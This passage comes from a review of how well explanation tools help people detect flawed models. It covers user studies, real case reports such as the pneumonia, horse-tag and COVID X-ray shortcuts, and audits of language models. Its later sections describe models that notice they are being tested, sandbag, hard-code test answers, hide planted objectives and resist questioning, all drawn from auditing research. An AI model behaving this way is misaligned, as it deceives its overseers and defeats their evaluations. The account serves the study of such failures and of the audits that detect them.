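Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers asked a question about each one and counted any sign of confusion, suspicion or wanting to test further as noticing it. Yet their average confidence that they understood the plots was 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted SHAP because it was popular and publicly available.

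Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the explanations so that the least important features appeared the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were not significantly less willing to deploy it or more likely to express suspicion. Across the whole survey, 18.3% of participants gave the model a low rating for readiness to deploy and 14.2% were neutral, which leaves about two-thirds in favour.

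Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score axis on plots for individual predictions, and only 1.9% did so for plots of the whole model. About half did not understand the plots at all. People who saw the additive model read its plots more accurately than people who saw SHAP plots, so a simpler model can help, but it may not be enough. Kaur and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which showing people a model's full workings could make them follow its mistakes, because they had too much information to take in.

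More experienced participants gave lower deployment ratings, but experience was only weakly related to scepticism. The correlation between experience and confidence in the model was −0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in confidence. The survey was also less realistic than the observed sessions, because participants couldn't explore the data themselves and nothing depended on their decision.

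Neither part of the study included people working without an explanation tool. We therefore know that people using these tools missed serious problems, but not whether they would have missed more or fewer without the tools.

### Turning a group of errors into a correct hypothesis

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) did include such a comparison in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* They studied programs that, like Barlow, search for groups of images on which a model makes many errors. Earlier evaluations had mostly tested whether people could describe what the images in a group had in common. Johnson and colleagues also checked whether the model did worse on images that fitted the description.

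The researchers used a network that detects objects in everyday photographs, and did not plant any flaws in it. Two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 groups of photographs containing an aeroplane, a train, a giraffe, skis or broccoli. For comparison, the researchers made 20 groups by picking photographs at random from those in which the network had missed the object. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced each one, and described where they thought the network did badly.

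The study produced 180 hypotheses. For each one, the researchers looked for up to 40 photographs that matched the description, and they found enough to test 136. They then measured the network's accuracy on the matching photographs and counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that type of object in general.

| Source of the group | Average number of 20 photographs that fitted the description | Correct hypotheses |
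|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Domino was significantly better than a random selection of errors, but PlaneSpot's advantage could have been due to chance. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong. A developer who acted on a wrong hypothesis might spend weeks collecting unnecessary photographs, or make the network worse on other groups.

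A description that fitted more of the photographs was no more likely to be correct (the rank correlation was 0.06). Hypotheses whose descriptions fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the programs deliberately select errors. Suppose a network misses 30% of trains, whether or not there is snow. It will miss about 30 of 100 trains photographed in snow. A program might show the developer 20 of these photographs, including 18 of the misses. All 20 contain snow and the network is wrong on 90% of them, so snow looks like the cause. The developer can't see the other 80, in which the network missed only about 12 trains.

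People also interpreted the same photographs differently. Three students described each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups and three different descriptions for 30%. A team could have several people write hypotheses separately, then test them all. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the software should also look for images that contradict a hypothesis, since existing tools tend to retrieve images similar to those that prompted it. In the snow example, photographs in which the network had detected a train in snow would quickly show the mistake.

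### Finding bugs with several explanations

People did better when they could move between several kinds of explanation. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners while designing an interactive tool for checking image classifiers, described in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022). The tool combined heatmaps, lists of the features the model used for each class, reference information about the subject, and a table showing which classes the model confused. In a second study, 18 people with machine-learning experience each spent an hour using the tool to decide whether a classifier of ten bird species was ready for release.

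The researchers had planted several flaws. For example, all the training photographs of gila woodpeckers contained a cactus, and the model learned to rely on it. Some of the test photographs had no cactus, which caused visible errors. The model also used water to recognise hooded mergansers, a kind of duck, but it still got them right because the test photographs of these birds contained water too.

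Two-thirds of the participants succeeded in finding bugs. They found an average of 3.5, counting a bug without a suitable fix as half, and the best participant found seven. Some of these results may have depended on prompting, because the researchers discussed four particular failures with participants after letting them explore. The study had no comparison group without the tool. Three people with a lot of computer vision experience found fewer than two bugs, and the researchers left them out of the charts because their way of working didn't suit the tool.

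Participants did not think to look for shortcuts behind correct answers unless the researchers prompted them, though some found one by accident. They usually started with classes that had many errors. Similarly, people in the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues judged models mainly by their answers. In both studies, a shortcut could go unnoticed because it produced the right answers.

The lists of features let participants tell that something was wrong without first finding an error, for example when "water" or "branch" appeared among the main features for a bird. Heatmaps for individual photographs were better for understanding rare mistakes. For instance, participants worked out that the model had called an American goldfinch a pine grosbeak because the lighting made part of the bird look red.

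Having several kinds of explanation also encouraged people to check their ideas, which most practitioners in the earlier interviews had not done. But some still wrongly assumed that whatever the heatmap highlighted in a correctly classified photograph must be a proper feature, and that whatever it highlighted in a misclassified one must be the problem. One participant decided from a few images that the model relied too much on colour, then looked only for evidence that confirmed it. Only two of the 18 asked how the software computed the heatmaps.

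### Newer studies

Two newer studies do not show whether people have become better at rejecting flawed models. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked suspicious concepts in models that base their answers on a list of recognisable concepts. The study had only six sessions and mainly tested a repair method. The students were asked to look for spurious concepts, so they were more like the warned participants in the 2022 study than like a developer who suspects nothing.

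*From Attribution to Action* (2026) describes interviews in which experts completed two debugging tasks. In each task, they first used attributions alone and then tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity to see how its output responds. Steering lets people test a suspicion instead of only viewing attributions, which should help with the uncritical acceptance that Kaur and colleagues observed. But the interviews focused on how experts reason, what they trust and which risks they see, rather than on whether steering helped. Because steering always came second, it would also be hard to separate its benefit from that of having already worked on the problem.

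### What developers say they do

Interviews can show which tools organisations use, but not whether the tools work. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. About 20 were data scientists who did not use explanation tools. They wanted help finding inputs on which their models did badly, and one asked how to assign importance to features that affect each other.

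The other 30 or so described how their organisations used explanations. Engineers were the most common users, and they mainly used explanations to check models before release. Few organisations showed explanations to the people affected by a model's decisions. The most popular method was scoring individual features, especially with Shapley values, on which SHAP is based. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they probably paid more attention to such checks than most companies.

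Outside research, the interviewees reported using only explanations of single predictions, not explanations of a whole model. If this is still common, developers lack the kind of overview that helped Balayn's participants notice "water".

Organisations also tended to judge an explanation by whether it agreed with an expert's intuition. Disagreement is a useful warning, and engineers told Bhatt and colleagues that they used explanations to find such inconsistencies. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because people can make sense of wrong explanations. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, a participant who saw the rearranged feature names still wrote a plausible justification of the model's prediction. One research scientist said that management strongly promoted explanations, and Bhatt and colleagues add that using them sometimes became a formality.

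More recent interviews suggest that much of the work is still manual. In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), practitioners described using tracking software such as Weights & Biases, which records a model's behaviour, and the testing routine CheckList. But many inspected failures by hand. Some relied on print statements, logs and small tests, and one wrote scripts to tabulate the details of every failure. Another preferred to ask ChatGPT to write debugging code. A table of failures is a good start for finding visible errors, but it would leave out every case where the model reached the right answer through a shortcut.

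### What official rules ask for

Some developers also have to satisfy regulators. When Bhatt and colleagues conducted their interviews, financial organisations had to audit every model internally before using it, with tests drawn from sources such as SR 11-7, US guidance on the models banks use. In their summary, validation should assess whether a model is conceptually sound, monitor it in use and compare it with benchmarks, and check its past predictions against actual outcomes. Data scientists saw explanations as a way to assess soundness. They also wanted to make small changes to inputs and look for unexpectedly large changes in the output, which could reveal an unstable model. An auditor should record the results of such tests as well as the explanation, because people readily accept plausible explanations.

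## Case reports from real systems

Case reports mostly describe flaws that nobody planted, unlike experiments and user studies, where researchers usually choose the flaw. Case reports can therefore show how people come to suspect a flaw in practice, how they test that suspicion, and whether they do so before release.

### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as low risk

In the mid-1990s, a large US research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project nevertheless decided not to use the neural networks on patients.

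The project found the problem through another model it had trained, one that learns readable rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk could have led doctors to send them home without the care they needed.

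Accuracy on held-out data could not have revealed this problem, because the asthma patients in that data had also received intensive care. The pattern would have failed only once the model began to influence who was admitted. Medical knowledge was enough to show that the pattern was misleading, and testing it directly would have meant withholding care from some patients.

Because the neural networks had trained on the same data, the team inferred that they had also learned that asthma lowers risk. A counterfactual probe could have checked this by changing "asthma" to "no asthma" in patients' records and seeing whether the predicted risk rose. The team knew several ways to correct for asthma, but they held the networks back because they could not tell what similar patterns the networks might have learned, for example about pregnant women. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned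 the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct that by changing a single weight. They made this choice before any clinical trial, and nobody knows whether the more accurate networks would have done more good than harm.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a generalised additive model with some interactions between pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so a readable model did not have to be less accurate. Its curves showed the asthma pattern again, as well as a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect these patients also got earlier or more aggressive treatment, but present this as something to investigate.

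Some details of the curves were harder to interpret. Risk jumped slightly at age 67 and again at 86. The first jump may have occurred because retirement changed people's health insurance or activity. Caruana and colleagues suggest training on other samples to see whether the jump at 86 persists. This is sensible because people can find a plausible explanation for almost any bump in a curve.

### The horse classifier that read a copyright tag

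Researchers often use the name "Clever Hans" for a model that gets the right answer from an irrelevant cue. Hans was a horse who, around 1900, seemed able to count. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he was reading the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found similar behaviour in a model that recognised horses. The research model used an older technique, Fisher vectors, to label the 9,963 photographs in the public PASCAL VOC 2007 collection. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation showed that for some horse photographs the model relied mostly on the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

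The researchers then cut the tag out of horse photographs, which greatly lowered the model's "horse" score but hardly changed the score from a neural network trained for the same task. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These tests leave little doubt that the model used the tag.

The collection came from a public competition, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), its organisers and participants had overlooked the tags for many years. The paper adds that a single heatmap can be enough to expose such a flaw. Someone who checked heatmaps for ten random horse photographs would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one with the tag.

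Other flaws are harder to recognise. The neural network that ignored the tag used a different shortcut. It identified aeroplanes partly by the padding that software adds to make a photograph square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane photographs. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 types of object without noticing this. They found it only after grouping the heatmaps with SpRAy, and confirmed it by showing that changes to the padding strongly affected the network's output.

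A different neural network trained on the same photographs may have used the copyright tag. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) computed a range of plausible heatmaps for a horse photograph, and the tag was important even at the low end of the range. This is weaker evidence than testing the network on an edited image would provide.

### The wolf classifier was bad on purpose

Writers, including Delzer and Bender, often cite the horse classifier as an example of a shortcut alongside one that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Researchers planted the wolf classifier's flaw for *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) by training a simple model on 20 pictures, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

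The researchers deliberately used a bad model in a small user study. Participants first saw ten of its predictions without explanations, including a husky in snow that it labeled a wolf and a wolf without snow that it labeled a husky. At this stage, more than a third trusted the model, and slightly fewer than half mentioned snow as a possible factor in its predictions. Trust fell substantially after participants saw the explanations.

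The study is evidence that explanations can help people recognise a flaw, but the researchers had created the snow shortcut themselves, so no tool discovered it. Participants also had a clue from the model's two mistakes. A developer would not have that clue if the same shortcut worked on her held-out data.

### COVID-19 models that recognised the source of the X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research teams published models that seemed to detect the disease accurately from chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) investigated this approach. The three researchers had suspected a problem because of how the teams collected their data, according to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where they worked. X-rays of patients with COVID came from one source and X-rays of other patients from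 another, so any consistent difference between the sources would predict the diagnosis.

DeGrave and colleagues trained their own networks in the same way, on 408 COVID X-rays gathered from publications and websites and 112,120 other X-rays from a single US hospital. They tested these networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They also did the reverse, training networks on the Spanish images and testing them on the original collection. AUCs were about 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources as the training data. On outside images, the AUC was 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

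The gap remained when the researchers checked two other possible causes. Simpler models, which might have relied less on shortcuts, showed the same gap. Some Spanish patients with COVID might have had no visible signs of it, so the researchers also counted only patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease, according to a radiologist, and the gap was still there.

Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image or the left-right markers, which suggested that the networks were using those too. The researchers also trained a generator to make X-rays without COVID look like X-rays with COVID, and the reverse. The generator changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often added or removed markers too.

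DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between an X-ray with COVID and one without. The swap raised the predicted probability of COVID for the X-ray without it from about one in a million to about 50%. For the X-ray with COVID, the probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, which would not change the diagnosis at any ordinary cut-off. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the prediction for the COVID X-ray by more than the marker did, and only four raised the prediction for the other X-ray by more. The marker clearly mattered for these two images, but estimating how often it changes a diagnosis would take a larger sample.

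Even the scores on outside data may have been too high, because the patients' positions in the image differed between COVID and non-COVID X-rays in both collections. A network could use this difference as a shortcut in either one.

The researchers had tested copies of published methods, not the original models. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. At least one of them, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether the hospitals used it in patient care or only for research. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review that found a lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic, and gives shortcuts as a major reason.

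### Skin-cancer apps that responded to colour

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin-lesion classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, later published as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). They tested how well all five distinguished melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two of the classifiers were phone apps that consumers could already download, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The other three came from research, and one of them was an early version of a product later approved in Europe.

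A heatmap cannot separate a lesion's colour from the skin's texture where the two overlap, so the researchers trained a generator for each classifier to alter real images until the classifier's output favoured "benign" or "malignant". Two dermatologists independently compared the image pairs and described the differences, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which image it had classified as malignant.

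The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, which dermatologists also use. But some classifiers responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin or an overall pink tint. To confirm the tint's effect, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 images and ran the classifiers again. As the generated images had suggested, making an image pinker pushed Scanoma towards "malignant" and a research model called DeepDerm towards "benign". The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. Tint can depend on the lighting and the camera, so sensitivity to it is a serious weakness in software that people use at home.

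DeGrave and colleagues could not reliably change most of the other features one at a time, so the evidence for those comes only from the generated images. It is also uncertain why the classifiers would use these features. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), the study's co-author Roxana Daneshjou suggests that a classifier might link hair with melanoma because its training images happened to show many melanomas on hairy skin. Yet in images taken through a dermatologist's magnifying instrument, the researchers usually found hair associated with "benign". Darker surrounding skin was associated with "malignant", but the generated images could not show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or lighting.

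None of the five performed satisfactorily on a dataset absent from all their training data. An ordinary test on outside data would therefore have shown the developers that something was wrong, and the audit gave them specific causes to investigate. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues have since used generated images to explain pathology models (*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, 2026).

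### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Foundation models learn from unlabelled data (unsupervised learning), and any shortcut they pick up can carry over to everything built on them. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts in several public models.

Researchers used PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images, to build a COVID-19 classifier, which scored 88.6% when patients with and without COVID were given equal weight. It classified every X-ray from a large US hospital collection correctly, but on X-rays from publications and websites, it wrongly diagnosed COVID in 40% of the patients who didn't have it. The researchers used an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation that shows which features make a model treat two images as similar. It highlighted printed text that appeared on both X-rays in a pair.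 The text is a likely cause of the false diagnoses, but the evidence comes mainly from this explanation and the difference between the two sources, rather than from editing the text and retesting the model.

Explanations suggested that CLIP, a general-purpose image model, matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. When the researchers added the logo to every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models did not rely on the logo, but in pictures of fish they responded to the people and largely ignored the fish. On a balanced set of pictures that all contained people, one model's accuracy at naming the fish fell from 83.1% to 75.6%.

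The largest effect was in a simple model for factory inspection, which flags a product as defective if its photograph differs too much from photographs of good products. Heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, but part of the model's score came from the background. Kauffmann and colleagues separated coarse from fine detail in the explanation and found that the background's contribution came mainly from very fine detail. They then switched to resizing software that produces better images and smooths such detail away. The share of defective products that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%.

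This was a simulation on public data, so no factory shipped the missed products. The new software generally lowered the model's scores, so a developer might have recovered some of the loss by resetting the cut-off.

### The sepsis model that passed its internal checks

Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Outside evaluations then found, without the help of explanation tools, that it performed much worse than it had in Epic's internal evaluations. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports outside AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

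*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible reasons. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, although doctors often prescribe them because they already suspect an infection. Another is that evaluators compared its predictions with labels that did not follow a clinical definition of sepsis.

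Epic could have looked for both problems before release. The model was a form of logistic regression, so its developers could read the weight on antibiotics directly. They could also have measured its AUC using only the predictions made before a doctor had ordered treatment or tests for infection. A sharp drop would have meant that the model depended on doctors' suspicions. Testing it at new hospitals with a clinical definition of sepsis would have shown whether it stayed accurate there.

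Wong and colleagues ran these checks on the second version, which Epic released in 2022 and which each hospital system adjusts to its own data. They followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems after the new version went into use.

| Measure, range across four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis, with the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

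When the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor's first relevant order, the second version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. This suggests that the model mostly isn't just repeating what doctors already suspect. But at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. The cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital could not safely use another hospital's cut-off. The results also leave out the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases that developed within the first hour, before a blood count was available.

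The new version was clearly better at all four health systems, yet more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

### What published cases leave out

Few of these investigations happened in time to influence a release.

| Model | First warning | Stage when the flaw came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia risk | A readable rule in another model | Before a clinical trial |
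| Horse photographs | Heatmaps | During research, with no product planned |
| COVID-19 X-rays | The way teams had collected the data | After publication, with clinical use unclear |
| Skin lesions | Generated images and dermatologists | After two apps had reached consumers |
| CLIP and PubMedCLIP | Explanations of similarity | After public release |
| Factory inspection | Heatmaps and analysis of fine detail | In a simulation |
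| Sepsis, version 1 | Outside evaluations | After hundreds of hospitals had adopted it |

The pneumonia case is the only one in which a warning clearly kept a model away from patients. That warning came from a readable model trained on the same data, not from a tool that explained the neural networks. The other cases show that explanation tools can find real flaws, and developers could have used most of these tools earlier. But these cases don't show how often developers use the tools that early, or how often the results change their decisions.

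The people who found these problems also tended to know the subject. In the pneumonia case, someone had to recognise that asthma makes the disease more dangerous. DeGrave and Janizek were training as both doctors and computer scientists when they studied the COVID-19 models, and the skin audit depended on dermatologists. Anyone can see that a copyright tag is not part of a horse, but a developer working alone could easily mistake a medical shortcut for a sign of disease.

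Selective reporting is a further problem, because researchers have good reason to publish a striking flaw and much less reason to publish a search that found nothing. Suppose the literature contains ten shortcuts that explanation tools discovered. The tools would have caught 83% of shortcuts if researchers had searched 12 models with shortcuts, but only 5% if they had searched 200. The published cases would look the same either way. False alarms are just as hard to count, because a team has little to report when it investigates an image corner that the tool highlighted and finds that the model ignores it.

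We usually learn about a missed flaw only when a later search finds it. We know about the aeroplane padding because SpRAy revealed what people had overlooked in the heatmaps, and about the chest-pain pattern because Caruana and colleagues reexamined data from the 1990s. Limited access to models also leaves gaps in the record. In the skin audit, the developers of several other classifiers declined to share their full models, so outsiders could not examine them in the same way.

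*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* is a rare published search that includes negative results. The researchers trained networks to detect particular shortcuts and checked that they worked before applying them to four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. They found differences in sharpness and contrast that a model could exploit in one collection, COVIDx, but not in the other three, which medical professionals had curated. Because the detectors had been tested successfully, the negative results are evidence that the three collections lack the shortcuts the detectors were built to find, but not that they lack other shortcuts. One of the three, BIMCV, also supplied the COVID images for the Spanish data on which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks that did poorly on data from elsewhere. The non-COVID images came from a separate source, and the networks may have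 used differences between the two sources, which a check of BIMCV alone could not reveal.

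## Audits of language models before release

The models in the earlier cases returned a diagnosis, a label or a risk score, so investigators knew which output to explain. A language model writes text of varying length on almost any subject, so a developer has to decide which part of the text to study before asking what it depends on. The open-ended output also makes several checks that suit image classifiers and credit models harder to run.

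### What changes when a model writes free text

A language model has no fixed list of features. Hall's credit model had 23 columns, and he could plot the predicted risk against any of them. A prompt may contain hundreds of words, and the response may depend on any of them, on their order, or on something they only imply, such as the user's job. To measure how often the model makes a mistake, the developer has to turn the mistake into a yes-or-no question that a person or another model can answer for each response.

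Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that in November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned that safety test scores can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and even on the order of the answer options. Anthropic also advised developers to check AI graders against human experts and to test long conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

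Responses also vary between runs, because the software normally picks each word partly at random. If a behaviour occurs in 30% of responses, a developer who samples one response has a 70% chance of missing it, while one who samples ten has less than a 3% chance. If it occurs in 1% of responses, the chance of missing it is still 74% after 30 responses. Developers therefore have to compare rates over many responses rather than compare two single responses.

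Data held out for testing can end up in a language model's training data, because developers train these models on huge collections of internet text, which may include published test questions and their answers. This is called contamination. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test questions were in the training data, and the model has memorised those answers and gets 60% of the other questions right. It will score 68%, although 60% is the better guide to how it will do on new questions.

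Memorisation can cause errors as well. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, investigated a model that kept giving a wrong answer to a problem although its reasoning had reached the right one. They traced the error to a copy of the problem in the training data with the wrong answer attached. A developer who suspects memorisation can change the numbers in a problem and see whether the model still gives the old answer.

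Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) explains that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, made-up data and obstacles that look designed to test them. The resulting distribution shift can make a model behave better or worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. The tests were therefore useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often a model would ignore a warning in real use.

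### Tools that read internal activity

A model that recognises a test may not say so in its response. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, argue more generally that tests of behaviour are not robust to deceptive models, which is one reason developers also use white-box tools. As a language model reads or writes, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). White-box tools are meant to turn these numbers into something a person can read.

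The features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary start out unnamed, so another language model usually labels them based on passages in which they are active. The developer then sees a set of labels for each token, such as "AI regulation" or "competitive programming". A wrong or vague label will mislead her even if the feature is real.

An activation oracle only answers questions, such as "Does the model think the user is a doctor?", so the developer has to know what to ask. The oracle may also invent an answer, which *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes as confabulation.

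A natural-language autoencoder describes a model's internal activity without needing labels or questions. It consists of two networks that both start as copies of the model under study. One turns the numbers the model computes for a token into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Researchers train the two together, rewarding accurate reconstruction. The descriptions must therefore carry information about the model's activity, but training doesn't directly reward them for being true or readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training, for example by revealing a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation.

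### Auditing games with planted behaviours

Researchers can test explanation tools by planting a behaviour in a language model, as they plant flaws in image models. In an auditing game, auditors investigate the model without knowing what the behaviour is. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit weaknesses in the way its training was scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

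This shows that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to estimate how often audits succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. Running more games is hard because each one takes a lot of the participants' time, and people can't play again once they know the answer. In a separate game run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

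Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta. One version flattered every user, one invented citations about AI safety, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on documents that described the behaviour. They also trained all the models not to admit their behaviour, and half resisted questioning more strongly than the rest. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

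The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it also had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess matched. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times, which made 896 runs per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
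|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words are supplied, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

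The agent's improvement over chat alone came from the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three tools, it succeeded in only 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs where plain-text continuation was available, the agent never used it.

The agent's average success rate of 58.0% with the best tool depends heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviours. The agent succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, which implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. Having a model continue plain text probably works well on the models trained on documents because they learned the behaviours from plain text. A developer who doesn't know where an unwanted behaviour came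 from can't assume the method will work as well.

The success rate also leaves out false alarms. A run could count as successful even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong, and a developer would have to check all ten. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models, so the results for those models may be slightly too good.

### Where white-box tools helped

AuditBench included five white-box tools: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and a method that reads the model's provisional next word from a middle layer. Their average effect varied with the type of model.

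| How the model learned the behaviour | Resistance to questioning | Change in success rate with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lower | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Lower | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Higher | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Higher | −3.8 points |

Averaged over the four types of model, the change in success is close to zero, largely because steering towards honesty lowered success by 13 points overall. These figures imply that the other four tools raised it by about 3 points on average. Either of the losses in the table could also be due to chance, because the comparison with ordinary chat uses 224 runs for each type of model.

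White-box tools helped a great deal with some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but two of the prompting tools did slightly better, with 15 each.

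No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. Having the model write the user's next message exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

Useful evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. On a model that cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty often made them output confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. Participants in Kaur's and Johnson's studies also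 had trouble turning evidence into a correct hypothesis.

### CHIVE: explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that language models learned in ordinary training. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps.

1. **Sample.** The model under study responds 30 times to each prompt. Most prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots.
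2. **Screen.** Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and the question stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent proposes causes and tests them with about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, it collects 30 new responses and a separate model answers the yes-or-no question for each one.
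4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only investigations with high scores.

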